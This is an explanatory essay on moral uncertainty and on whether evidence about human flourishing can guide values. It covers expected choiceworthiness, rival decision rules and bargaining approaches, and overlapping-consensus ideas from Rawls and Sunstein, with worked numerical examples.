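# Evidence about human flourishing as a guide to values under moral uncertainty

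## Moral uncertainty, flourishing and the ways facts could guide values

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory or principle is true, rather than about ordinary facts. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) introduce it with the example of Alice, who has £20 to spend. She could buy dinner at a pleasant restaurant or pay for four insecticide-treated bed nets, which would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows every relevant fact about what the money would do, but she doesn't know whether buying the dinner is morally permissible because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

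More information about bed nets won't help her, but another kind of information might. People know a good deal about what makes lives go well or badly, which arrangements keep groups cooperating, and which lead them to ruin the land they live on. We might naturally hope that some of this knowledge bears on what to value as well as how to get it.

### Factual and moral uncertainty

Two medical cases from the same book show the difference between the two kinds of doubt. In one, a doctor named Susan thinks her patient, Greg, is equally likely to have condition A or condition C. One drug cures A but kills anyone with C, another cures C but kills anyone with A, and a third almost completely cures either condition. Susan's doubt is about which condition Greg has, so a test that distinguished the two would end it.

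In the other case, Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients: Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. If Anne gets the whole vial, she survives with 50 units of welfare. If Charlotte gets it, she recovers fully, with 100. If Susan splits it, each ends up with 49. Susan knows all this, and she is certain that welfare should be added up. But she thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's, and she can't settle that question with a blood test.

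In both cases the middle option looks like the sensible one, even though Susan knows it isn't the best. How to turn that thought into a rule is a separate problem. (The leading proposal is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means weighting the strength of each theory's reasons for an option by one's confidence in the theory.)

Outside the thought experiments, the two kinds of doubt usually occur together. Someone unsure whether it is wrong to eat fish may be unsure whether fish feel pain, whether their pain matters, or both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* separates the two by reserving "moral uncertainty" for doubt about fundamental moral principles, meaning those that do not follow from some other moral principle together with facts. "Causing pain is wrong, whoever feels it" might be fundamental, but "eating fish is wrong" is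 probably not.

Philosophers express this doubt in credences. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1. Alice might have a credence of 0.6 that she does nothing wrong by eating out and 0.4 that she does. These numbers describe her state of mind, or the state of mind that her evidence would justify. She need not have measured anything, and MacAskill and colleagues say that their argument doesn't depend on exact values and that vague credences would serve as well. The numbers aren't frequencies, because a fundamental moral principle, if true, is true in every case.

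MacAskill and colleagues argue against being confident in our moral views because ethics is difficult, people who have thought about it equally hard disagree, and people tend to be overconfident in general. In the psychological studies they cite, people who said they were 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time. Nobody can run the same check on fundamental moral beliefs, because there is no list of correct answers to compare them with. But people are overconfident in nearly every domain where anyone can check, and it would be odd if ethics were an exception. This inference uses a psychological finding to lower our confidence about right and wrong, so it is a small example of a fact guiding a moral belief.

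### What the moral theories dispute

A moral theory is a general account of what makes acts right or outcomes good. According to utilitarianism, the only moral requirement is to maximise total well-being. On a rights-based theory, people have claims, such as a claim not to be killed, that others may not override merely to produce more good. Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, is mainly concerned with which character traits make someone a good person and what a person with those traits would do. For contractualists, the correct moral norms are those that ideally reasonable people would consent to, or that nobody could reasonably reject.

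These theories disagree about how Alice should spend her £20. In any utilitarian calculation, protecting eight children from malaria outweighs one pleasant dinner. Many defenders of rights would answer that the money is hers and that she violates no one's rights by spending it on dinner. A virtue ethicist would ask what a generous person would do with £20, and probably also whether a generous person would ever go out to dinner. A contractualist would compare the complaint a child at risk of malaria could make against a principle that permits the dinner with the complaint Alice could make against one that forbids it. Each theory has many versions, some of which would give a different answer. Alice might also be unsure about a single consideration, such as whether failing to save someone is as bad as harming them, rather than about whole theories.

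All of these theories include well-being, but only utilitarianism is based on it alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the term for what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to what is merely useful to them, and remarks that nobody would give any credence to a moral theory on which well-being did not matter at all. Flourishing is a looser word for a life going well, which may include happiness, health, relationships, meaning and character. There are three standard, competing views about what belongs on that list.

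Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The best-known objection uses Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give you any experiences you wanted for the rest of your life. It would never break down, and you wouldn't know you were plugged in. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels from the inside.

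Desire theorists can explain the refusal. They hold that well-being consists in getting what you want, and someone who wants to write a great novel doesn't get that by hallucinating that they have written one. But their theory has difficulty with strange desires. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician, fully informed about her options, whose overriding desire is to count the blades of grass on the lawns of Harvard. Desire theory seems to imply that this is the best life for her, which seems doubtful.

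Defenders of objective list theories say that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people in a way that does not reduce to pleasure or satisfied desire. Critics call this élitist because it implies that a thing can be good for someone who neither enjoys it nor wants it.

The choice between these accounts affects what counts as a finding about flourishing. For example, people might report deep contentment after giving up their ambitions and losing touch with their friends. A hedonist who trusts the reports will say they are doing well. A desire theorist will want to know whether they stopped wanting what they had aimed for or only lost hope of getting it. A list theorist who counts friendship as a good will say they have lost something, whatever they report.

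Even if we knew what is good for people, we would still face the moral questions of who owes it to them and what may be done to them to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on well-being points out that someone can hold a highly elitist view of the good life and still accept a strict liberal ban on interfering with how anybody lives.

### Guides and foundations

Suppose someone divides her credence among several moral theories. The question is whether findings about how people and societies fare can give her good reason to choose differently, and what else she must accept for that inference to work.

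Someone could treat facts about flourishing as evidence about what is right without claiming that "right" means "conducive to flourishing", or that flourishing is what makes right acts right. Similarly, a doctor who reads 39.5°C on a thermometer learns something about whether the patient is ill, even though health isn't a temperature. The doctor doesn't need a philosophical definition of health to use the reading.

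Economists have debated a closely related idea. They often measure welfare by how far people get what they prefer. An obvious objection is that people sometimes prefer things out of ignorance or for other people's sake. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, accept this objection and conclude that welfare is not preference satisfaction. But they argue that welfare economics needs preferences only as evidence of welfare. When people pursue their own interests and judge them reasonably well, their preferences reliably indicate what is good for them, whichever theory of well-being is true. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, argues that a choice is evidence only if the chooser has true beliefs about the options, judges competently what would benefit her, and aims at her own benefit. A smoker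 who knows that smoking is bad for him but smokes anyway fails the last condition, as does a hungry man who gives his sandwich to a stranger.

Hausman concedes that an economist needs some prior notion of what is good for people to tell when these conditions hold. He thinks platitudes are enough, such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse. Hersch replies that the same platitudes support life-satisfaction surveys and objective measures such as life expectancy just as well. When the measures conflict about a policy, the platitudes give no basis for choosing which one to follow. Sarch (2015) makes the related point that someone still has to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or at least the best evidence available.

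The distinction between a guide and a foundation survives both replies, but they add a requirement. A guide has to be calibrated, which takes some independent way of recognising what it is supposed to track. Doctors could recognise very sick people long before anyone built a thermometer. It is much less clear whether anyone can recognise wrong acts in a comparable way before settling which moral theory is true.

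### Three routes from facts to values

Facts most often matter in a familiar way, by changing what a moral theory recommends without changing the theory. Suppose Alice learns that mosquitoes in the region have become resistant to the insecticide, and that the nets have stopped protecting anyone. The utilitarian argument for buying them no longer works, but she has no less reason to believe utilitarianism. *Moral Epistemology* (Clarke-Doane, 2014) describes many moral principles as having the form "if x is F, then x is M", where F is a descriptive term and M a moral one. Observation can establish that David hit his friend, which bears on whether he acted wrongly, but the general principle connecting hitting a friend with acting wrongly seems to come from reflection. No further premise is needed, because the theory connects the fact to the verdict. But facts used this way cannot alone tell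 Alice which theory to believe.

Some philosophers hold what Sarah McGrath calls generic rationalism, the view that people know the core truths of morality without evidence from experience, and that evidence matters only when they apply them. McGrath argues that evidence can also change credence in a moral claim more directly, as Phillips (2020) explains in *Moral Knowledge*, a review of McGrath's book of the same name. McGrath's schematic example could be set in a hospital. You believe that lying to patients about their prognosis is seriously wrong, and that a certain colleague is a decent person who would never regularly do anything seriously wrong. Then you find out that she lies to patients about their prognosis every week, so your two beliefs can't both be true. You might think worse of your colleague, but depending on the details, the reasonable response might be to become less sure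 that such lies are seriously wrong.

Phillips finds this persuasive but adds that the discovery bears on the moral claim only because of the assumption about the colleague's character. Facts about flourishing would also need a bridge premise, which might be "if a moral code is correct, people who live by it tend to do well". Someone who accepts that premise should lower their credence in a code on learning that its adherents fare badly, but someone who rejects it has no such reason to. Whether anyone can defend such a premise is a form of the old problem of getting from "is" to "ought". Moral principles do not depend on facts for their truth, but facts could still be evidence about them, just as a calculator's display is good evidence about a sum whose answer doesn't depend on the calculator.

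Facts about how people form a moral belief can change how far to trust it, even if those facts have nothing to do with the belief's subject. Sinhababu (2022), in *The Reliable Route from Nonmoral Evidence to Moral Conclusions*, proposes identifying the psychological process behind the belief, estimating what proportion of the beliefs it produces are true, and adjusting credence in the moral belief to match. One can estimate that proportion without assuming the moral answer by looking at how the process performs on non-moral questions, or at how often it produces contradictions. For example, if one way of thinking leads half of a group to believe that eating meat is wrong and the other half to believe that it isn't, then half of those beliefs are false, whichever side is right.

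Sinhababu's character Ed shows why a way of thinking's record of error in one area is evidence about its reliability in another. Ed admits that wishful thinking has misled him about sports, investing and love, but he has paid to have his head frozen after death and insists that wishful thinking has never led him wrong about that, which should reassure nobody. A debunking argument works in a similar way, by tracing a belief to causes that had no connection with its truth. Both arguments require that moral judgements are beliefs, capable of being true or false, and the comparison with non-moral questions also requires that the same process produces both sorts of belief. Neither argument requires a definition of moral terms or a bridge premise about flourishing.

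The routes rest on different premises, so one can fail while another succeeds. A generic rationalist can use facts to work out what a principle implies for bed nets while denying that those facts count for or against the principle itself. Someone who thinks moral judgements express attitudes, and so are neither true nor false, has no use for Sinhababu's truth ratios but can still care whether the nets work. Someone who rejects every bridge premise about flourishing may still lose confidence in a moral conviction on learning that it began as wishful thinking.

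A single finding can even have opposing effects through different routes. Suppose researchers showed that strict promise-keeping makes life markedly better for people and those around them than breaking promises whenever it seems useful. A utilitarian would then have a new reason to keep promises strictly. With a suitable bridge premise, the finding would also raise credence in a theory on which promises bind for their own sake. But it might suggest that people believe promises bind in this way because the belief benefits them, and that they would believe it whether or not it was true. Someone could then keep her promises more strictly than before while being less sure that she owes it to anyone.

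## How to choose when uncertain between moral theories

If all the moral theories someone takes seriously favour the same option, she can choose it without deciding which theory is true. When they conflict, she needs a rule for choosing based on how likely she thinks each theory is to be true.

A hypothetical city can afford either cash payments to its poorer residents or a network of community clubs. The official in charge knows what each programme would do, but she divides her credence among three moral views: a hedonist view, an autonomy view that gives most weight to people's control over their own lives, and a relationship-centred view that gives most weight to the ties between people. For each view, she scores each programme's choiceworthiness, meaning how strong the reasons for it would be if that view were true.

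| View | Credence | Cash | Clubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonist | 0.40 | 6 | 4 |
| Autonomy | 0.35 | 8 | 3 |
| Relationship-centred | 0.25 | 2 | 9 |
| **Expected choiceworthiness** | | **5.7** | **4.9** |

The leading rule is to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

EC(A) = Σ C(Ti) · CW(A, Ti)

Here C(Ti) is her credence in theory Ti, CW(A, Ti) is the choiceworthiness of option A according to that theory, and Σ sums the products over all the theories. Cash gets (0.40 × 6) + (0.35 × 8) + (0.25 × 2) = 5.7. Clubs get (0.40 × 4) + (0.35 × 3) + (0.25 × 9) = 4.9, so she should fund cash.

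The rule depends on how much is at stake under each view as well as how likely each view is. The programmes' scores differ by seven points on the relationship-centred view but by only two on the hedonist one. If the relationship-centred score for clubs were 13 instead of 9, clubs would win by 5.9 to 5.7, even though the official would still be 75% confident that cash is the better choice.

### The analogy with factual risk

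Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under factual risk, works the same way. It multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. MacAskill and colleagues point out that nobody uses one decision theory for doubts about biology and another for everything else, and they think it would be arbitrary to make an exception for doubts about morality.

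We can assign a probability to a fundamental moral principle even if chance plays no part in whether it is true, just as we can in mathematics. Suppose a friend offers you a dollar if the thousandth digit of π is a 7, and you haven't worked it out. Ten cents is a fair price for the bet, even though the digit isn't a matter of chance.

In another of the book's examples, Sophie is sure that she ought not to eat any animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might need to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems bizarre.

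The analogy does not show that anyone should maximise expected value. Some decision theorists think a sensible person may give extra weight to the worst outcomes. MacAskill and colleagues are open to this view, and claim only that we should treat moral risk the same way as factual risk.

### The objection that moral credences are irrelevant

Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson reject the whole project because they think what someone ought to do depends on which moral theory is true, not on which theories she finds plausible. If the relationship-centred view is true, the official ought to fund the clubs, even if another option scores higher in her spreadsheet.

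Harman argues that false moral beliefs do not excuse people, so Hitler would be to blame for the Holocaust even if he had been certain it was right. In her view, believing that a wrong act is required is itself a way of caring too little about what makes it wrong. Weatherson adds that a good person cares about helping the needy and keeping promises, and that someone who worries about "doing right" as such is making a fetish of morality. He also sees a regress, because anyone unsure about morality may be equally unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on.

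MacAskill and colleagues reply that "ought" has two senses. Susan can split her vial between a human and a chimpanzee, which is slightly wrong on both of her theories but is the only option that doesn't risk a grave wrong. We can say that she ought to split it without expecting her to give up either theory, so we must be using "ought" in a different sense from the theories. MacAskill and Ord (2018) make the same point in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* by noting that the advice "Do what is right" doesn't help Susan, because she can't tell which act is right.

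The book also replies to the specific objections. Certainty alone does not excuse anyone, but Susan has weighed all the evidence she could get, which is very different from acting on blind faith. A decent person can care about the needy and also about whether she is acting wrongly. Weatherson himself accepts that someone may reasonably refrain from an act because it might be cowardly, and this already lets moral doubt guide action. The regress ends because people run out of doubts after a few levels, and they can apply a rule at the level where they stop.

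This is a good defence of asking what a conscientious person should do given her credences, but it doesn't show that she will act rightly. If her credences are terrible, she could follow the rule and do terrible things, and Harman and Weatherson can reply that this is the failure that matters. If they are right, a finding about flourishing doesn't change what the official ought to do just by making her more confident in the autonomy view. A finding about what cash does to people's lives might still change it, because the true theory, whichever it is, may make such facts relevant.

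### Rules that ignore the stakes

The simplest rival is My Favourite Theory, on which you act on whichever theory you find most likely. The official finds the hedonist view most likely, so she funds cash. She doesn't have to compare how much is at stake under each theory, which many people count as an advantage.

But her favourite theory depends on how she counts theories. Suppose she notices that her hedonism covers two versions, which differ over how to weigh brief pains against lasting ones, and gives each a credence of 0.20. Her autonomy view also covers two versions, at 0.18 and 0.17. The relationship-centred view, still at 0.25, is now her favourite, so under the rule she switches from cash to clubs, even though she has learned nothing new about either.

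Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, count two theories as one if you are certain that they will never differ on what you should do. MacAskill and Ord reply with the example of Tracy, who is 98% confident in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She is unsure exactly how much more, so she gives 1% credence to each of 98 versions, which differ on what to do in a few rare situations. Her remaining 2% is in utilitarianism, which makes it her favourite theory, so under the rule she should follow it even when the act it recommends is wrong according to all 98 versions of prioritarianism.

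My Favourite Option avoids this by selecting the option most likely to be right. For the official, that is cash, which has a 0.75 probability of being right however finely she divides her theories. But the rule still doesn't account for the stakes, so it would select cash whether the relationship-centred score for clubs were 13 or 13,000.

It also rules out compromises. Suppose the city could run smaller versions of both programmes, and this mix scores 5.5 on the hedonist view, 6 on the autonomy view and 8 on the relationship-centred view. Its expected choiceworthiness is 6.3, which beats cash. But it isn't the best option on any of the three views, so neither My Favourite Theory nor My Favourite Option could select it. For the same reason, both would stop Susan from splitting the vial.

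### Comparing stakes across theories

The table assumes that a point on the hedonist view is worth the same as a point on the relationship-centred view. Suppose the official multiplied both relationship-centred scores by ten, giving 20 and 90. The order of the programmes and the relative sizes of the gaps between options would not change, so this would be the same moral view in different units. Yet clubs would now win by 25.15 to 10.2. This is the problem of intertheoretic comparison, and many philosophers have thought it a decisive objection to the rule.

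An obvious remedy is to find something the theories agree about and use it to fix the units. Susan's case shows how much can depend on what we choose. Suppose that on her first theory a chimpanzee's welfare counts for a hundredth as much as a human's. Her second theory is the view that MacAskill and colleagues label "all animals are equal". To put it on the first theory's scale, we could give the welfare of Charlotte, a chimpanzee, the weight that the welfare of Anne, a human, has on the first theory, or we could lower the weight of Anne's welfare to that of Charlotte's.

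| Option | Chimpanzee counts 1/100 | Equal, chimpanzee raised | Equal, human lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Split | 49.49 | 98 | 0.98 |
| All to Charlotte | 1 | 100 | 1 |

Susan can make all animals equal either by raising the chimpanzee's value to the human's or by lowering the human's value to the chimpanzee's. If she divides her credence evenly and raises the chimpanzee's value, splitting the vial scores highest, with 73.7 against about 50 for either alternative. If she keeps the same credences but lowers the human's value, giving everything to Anne scores highest, but only by 25.25 to 25.24.

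If a theory says that chimpanzees matter as much as people, it seems more natural to read it as raising the value of chimpanzees than as lowering the value of people. Someone who becomes convinced of this theory doesn't usually start caring less about people. So when one theory looks like another with an extra concern added, we may be able to assume that both give the same value to the concerns they share.

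Other pairs of theories have no stable shared part. Utilitarians and prioritarians agree that saving two people in identical circumstances is twice as good as saving one, so we might use the value of saving the second person as a common unit. But the exchange rate between the theories would then depend on whom we save. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years each, and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. If both are 16, saving the second is worth 25 − 16 = 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. If both are 64, saving the second is still worth 9 to the utilitarian but √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian ones.

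For theories that can't be compared, the book proposes variance voting, which aims to give each theory "equal say" apart from the credence behind it. The method takes each theory's scores for the options, subtracts their average, and divides by their standard deviation, a measure of spread, so that every theory's scores have the same spread. It then multiplies the scores by the credence in each theory and adds them up as before.

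Ted Lockhart had earlier suggested equalising the gap between each theory's best and worst options instead. The objection to this uses the case of a person who has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that always forbids lying, and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possibility is ten billion lives of agony. With the gaps equalised, a lie is as bad on the first theory as all that agony is on the second. Even at 1% credence, this outweighs the deaths of her family, so she mustn't lie to a murderer at her door to save them. Equalising the spread does better because an absolutist theory puts nearly every act at one extreme or the other, so its scores have a large standard deviation for their range, and dividing by it shrinks them.

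In the cash-and-clubs case, variance voting gives each view's preferred programme +1 and the other −1. Cash totals 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50, and clubs total −0.50. With only two options, variance voting always makes the same choice as My Favourite Option. When the mixed plan is added, cash scores 0.44, the mixed plan 0.35 and clubs −0.79, so variance voting selects cash, whereas expected choiceworthiness selected the mixed plan. The mixed plan had won largely because so much was at stake on the relationship-centred view, and variance voting removes that advantage.

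Which answer is right depends on whether the original scores were comparable. Variance voting discards information about the stakes if they were, but if they weren't, 5.7 and 4.9 were meaningless. The method also needs a list of options, and counting one option as two slightly different ones would change the spread of every theory's scores. MacAskill and colleagues address this by giving each option a size, so that two halves of an option count for no more than the whole. The official would still have to decide what sizes to use.

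### Bargaining and the moral parliament

Another way to manage without a common scale is to imagine supporters of the theories negotiating. In a moral parliament, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed, each theory gets delegates in proportion to your credence in it, and you do what the delegates would agree on. If the official's hundred delegates just voted, cash would win by 75 to 25. But delegates can also trade. This decision matters little to the hedonists, so the relationship-centred delegates might get the hedonists' 40 votes for clubs by promising to support something that matters more to them, such as a pain clinic. Each group only has to judge which issues matter most on its own theory.

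John Nash's theory of bargaining gives a more exact version. It selects the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains, compared with what they would get if talks failed. We can weight each party, here a moral view, by raising its gain to the power of our credence in that view. Suppose the city can divide its budget in any proportion, benefits are proportional to the money spent, and on each view failing to agree is exactly as bad as funding only the less favoured programme. If p is the share spent on cash, the gains are 2p, 5p and 7(1 − p). The product (2p)^0.40 × (5p)^0.35 × (7(1 − p))^0.25 is largest when p is 0.75, so three quarters of the money goes to cash. Multiplying the relationship-centred scores by ten would not change that answer.

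But the answer does depend on what happens if talks fail. If the city would then fund cash, the hedonist and autonomy delegates have no reason to give anything up, and all the money goes to cash. Unlike real negotiators, the official has to imagine the fallback, and it is hard to see what would make one fallback the correct one.

### Theories without numbers

Some moral views rank options without measuring how far apart they are, and others don't rank them at all. According to Kant, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes little sense to ask which gap is larger. The Ten Commandments list instructions without giving them scores.

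For theories that only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues borrow a voting system, the Borda Rule. An option's score on a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. Its total is the sum of these scores, each multiplied by the credence in that theory. Their example is Julia, a judge who is nearly sure that a defendant is innocent but expects deadly riots if she acquits him. She can convict, order a retrial or acquit. Her credences, with each theory's ranking from best to worst, are 0.35 in a utilitarian theory (convict, retrial, acquit), 0.34 in common-sense morality (retrial, acquit, convict) and 0.31 in a theory of strict duties (acquit, retrial, convict).

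Under both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, Julia would convict an innocent man because of a one-percentage-point difference in credence. Under the Borda Rule, a retrial wins with a score of 0.68, ahead of acquittal at −0.08 and conviction at −0.60. This result seems much better, since Julia is certain that a retrial is at least second best. In the cash and clubs case, the Borda Rule favours cash, again because 0.75 of the credence supports it.

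### Swamping

Even when theories share a scale, sensitivity to the stakes can let a very improbable theory determine the choice, a problem philosophers call swamping. Suppose the official gives a credence of 0.001 to a fourth theory, on which cash payments are a monstrous wrong with a score of −10,000 and clubs score 0. If she scales down her other credences to make room, the expected choiceworthiness of cash falls from 5.7 to about −4.3, below that of clubs. The fourth theory has then changed her choice, although she is 99.9% sure that it is false.

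It is partly desirable that a theory with high stakes can sway a decision even when we give it low credence. People wear seatbelts even though they don't expect to crash. But a low-credence theory doesn't always win. MacAskill and colleagues show this using Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries must give away much of their income. They put the cost of saving a child's life at about $3,200. By common-sense morality, it is wrong to let a child drown to save that sum, and they think it would still be wrong if the money only prevented a one-in-ten chance of drowning. At one in a hundred they are much less sure. So the stakes if Singer is right are at least ten times, but perhaps less than a hundred times, the stakes if he is wrong. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in Singer's conclusion should give, while someone with a credence below 0.01 may keep the money.

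That helps with moderate stakes, but not with a theory whose stakes have no upper limit. Variance voting would cap that theory's influence, but the book recommends it only when theories can't be compared. With infinite stakes, an option's expected choiceworthiness can be undefined, as when the option is infinitely good on one theory and infinitely bad on another.

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, traces swamping, incomparability and the lack of numbers to a single source, which is that the rule takes its scores from the moral theories. Decision theory normally takes them from the person choosing. The proposed remedy is to score each option by how much the person would desire it, all things considered, if the theory were true:

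ED(A) = Σ d(A | Ti) · P(Ti)

P(Ti) is again her credence in the theory, and d(A | Ti) is how strongly she desires A on the supposition that Ti is true. Even if a theory forbids all lying without scoring how bad it is, she can suppose the theory is true and ask how much she would want to tell a friend the truth about his terrible singing. The results all measure her own desires, so they share one scale. She may also find that she wouldn't care ten thousand points' worth about the fourth theory even if it were true, in which case it won't dominate her decision.

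The philosopher Richard Bradley doubts that desires formed under different suppositions can be compared. Makins replies that we easily compare beliefs this way. For example, we can ask whether rain in London given rain in Leeds is more likely than tuberculosis given a positive test. But probabilities all run from 0 to 1, while desires have no fixed limits, so the comparison with beliefs only partly answers Bradley's doubt.

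The remedy also changes the question from how to do right to how to pursue whatever one wants, morality included. An official who wouldn't care if the relationship-centred view turned out to be true may ignore it. Makins accepts this, and says the official's lack of concern might be a moral failing but isn't irrational. An official who would care exactly as much as each theory requires gets her original scores back, and the swamping returns. That is arguably the right result, but it means the remedy helps least when someone is most worried about acting wrongly.

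### Credences that change with the context

All these rules give a theory the same credence whichever option is under consideration. Szabo and Modgil (2025) drop that assumption in *Accounting for Context*. They consider machines that must act on the moral views of a divided public, and they use a theory's credence to represent the share of people who support it. They argue that a theory should count for less where the machine can't apply it reliably, and that how reliably it can do so may differ between options.

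Their example is a firefighting robot in a burning hospital. It can save either a store of insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right one. On a simple utilitarian theory, which has credence 0.6, the left room scores 1 and the right room 0. On a second theory, which has credence 0.4, the robot follows a rule about saving lives if it has one and otherwise calculates consequences. On this theory, the left room scores 4 and the right room 3, so the left room is better on both theories.

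The robot is bad at predicting consequences, so Szabo and Modgil multiply a theory's credence by 0.1 wherever the theory relies on such predictions, then rescale the credences to add up to 1. For the left room, both theories rely on predictions, so the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4 and the expected score is 2.2. For the right room, the second theory relies on its rule instead, so its credence rises to 0.87. The expected score there is 2.61, so the robot goes right.

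This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires that an option every theory ranks higher should also rank higher overall. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of rules, including maximising expected choiceworthiness, can violate the principle. They regard this as a form of Simpson's paradox, not a defect. For example, a university can admit women at a higher rate than men in every department but at a lower rate overall, if a larger share of the women apply to departments that reject most applicants.

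A less paradoxical way to handle the robot's problem is to account for its poor forecasting in its figures for the insulin, since poor forecasting is hardly a reason to think utilitarianism less likely to be true. Similarly, a city that knows much more about cash payments than about clubs has reason to doubt its scores for the clubs, but hardly any reason to doubt a moral theory. If the official accounts for that doubt in the scores, by averaging over the ways the clubs might turn out, she can use the same credences for both programmes and will never choose one that is worse than the other on every view she holds.

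## What facts can settle while the moral theories stay as they are

New facts can change which option someone should choose without changing her confidence in any moral theory. Suppose the official choosing between cash payments and community clubs receives the results of a trial in which the city opened clubs in only some neighbourhoods. People in those neighbourhoods felt much happier from day to day than people elsewhere, so she raises the clubs' hedonist score from 4 to 8.

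| View | Credence | Cash | Clubs before trial | Clubs after trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonist | 0.40 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Autonomy | 0.35 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Relationship-centred | 0.25 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| **Expected choiceworthiness** | | **5.7** | **4.9** | **6.5** |

Clubs now win by 6.5 to 5.7, although her credences and her views about what matters haven't changed. To rely on this result, she has to believe that the trial measured what hedonists care about and that clubs would work as well in the rest of the city.

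The hedonist score decides the choice here because the other two views cancel out. The autonomy view favours cash by 5 points at a credence of 0.35, and the relationship-centred view favours clubs by 7 points at a credence of 0.25, so each margin is 1.75 when weighted by credence. An official with a credence of 0.60 in the autonomy view and 0.20 in each of the others would still fund cash after the same trial, by 6.4 to 5.2.

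On the autonomy view, cash is still better, but a second finding could change that. Suppose landlords respond to the payments by raising rents enough to take most of the money. Cash then gives people little extra control over their lives, and its autonomy score drops from 8 to 2. All three views now rank clubs above cash, so clubs have the higher expected choiceworthiness whatever the official's credences are. Multiplying one view's scores by ten wouldn't change this result, so she no longer has to compare the stakes across theories.

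### Why rival theories often favour the same things

Theories tend to agree about things that serve many different ends. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of physical health, which hedonists and desire theorists both think is usually good for people, though neither think it is good in itself. Illness hurts, stops people from doing what they want and keeps them away from their friends. Safety and trust also serve many ends. Parents who trust their neighbours can leave a child with them and go to work or choir practice. So a finding that a new well prevents cholera counts in favour of the well on almost any theory. Sunstein's *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that people who differ in their "ultimate standard" often agree about "secondary ends".

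This kind of agreement is stable because it doesn't depend on any one moral or factual belief. An official who gives up hedonism for desire theory still has reason to build the well, and if one of its benefits turns out to be smaller than she thought, the others remain. The agreement about clubs is more fragile, because if the city capped rents, tenants would keep the money and the autonomy view would favour cash again.

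MacAskill and colleagues describe a weaker kind of agreement, in which something is good according to some theories and neutral according to the rest. Objective list theorists count knowledge and the appreciation of beauty as good for people, and no rival theory of well-being implies that they make a life worse. So someone who is unsure which theory is true has some reason to promote them.

### Agreeing on practice without agreeing on reasons

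Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, asks how a democracy can hold together when its citizens will never all share one religion or philosophy unless the state forces them to. He thinks they can reach an overlapping consensus, in which every group supports the same principles for the main political and economic institutions, each for its own moral reasons. In his model case, three groups support the same basic liberties. The first belongs to a religion that teaches toleration. The second follows Kant or Mill and derives the liberties from a wider ideal of how to live. The third has no complete moral system and simply thinks that these political values normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

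Rawls contrasts this with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while it serves that side's interests. We can tell them apart by asking what each group would do if it became dominant. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that rulers had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so any toleration between them would have ended once one side was strong enough. In the model case, all three groups would keep supporting the liberties.

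Rawls also thinks a truce can become a consensus. People accept toleration because the alternative is endless civil war, then come to value what it does for them. If they later notice that it conflicts with their religion or philosophy, they may revise the religion or philosophy. The history of the Mormon Church, which Forethought cites as an example of pressure to conform, looks similar. The church endorsed polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. In cases like these, experience or pressure has changed the moral beliefs themselves, whereas the trial of the clubs changed only what the official's beliefs implied.

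People who disagree about general principles can often agree on a particular result and on a modest reason for it. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. For example, people may support protecting endangered species because they think we have obligations to nature, because the species keep ecosystems stable, or because an obscure plant might one day yield a medicine. They can pass the same law without deciding which reason is best. Sunstein describes the general method as moving to something more particular when people disagree about an abstraction. He is more interested in this kind of agreement than in the reverse case, described by Rawls, where people agree on general principles and may still argue about particular cases.

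When the United States Sentencing Commission wrote its guidelines, some people wanted its seven members to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but the members ranked them differently. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had evidence linking fine differences in punishment to differences in crime. The commission gave up on both theories and started from the average sentences judges had imposed. Stephen Breyer, a member who later joined the Supreme Court, said they hadn't worked the whole thing out rationally because "we couldn't". Better data on deterrence might have helped the members who cared about deterrence, but it wouldn't have helped the others decide what a burglar deserves.

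Sunstein thinks such agreements help people live together, partly because those on the losing side "lose a decision, but not the world". But people with different reasons for a policy will respond differently to new facts about it. Suppose biologists showed that a rare beetle has no medical use and that its ecosystem does not depend on it. Two of the three reasons for protecting it would no longer apply, and people who had voted together would find out how much they disagreed.

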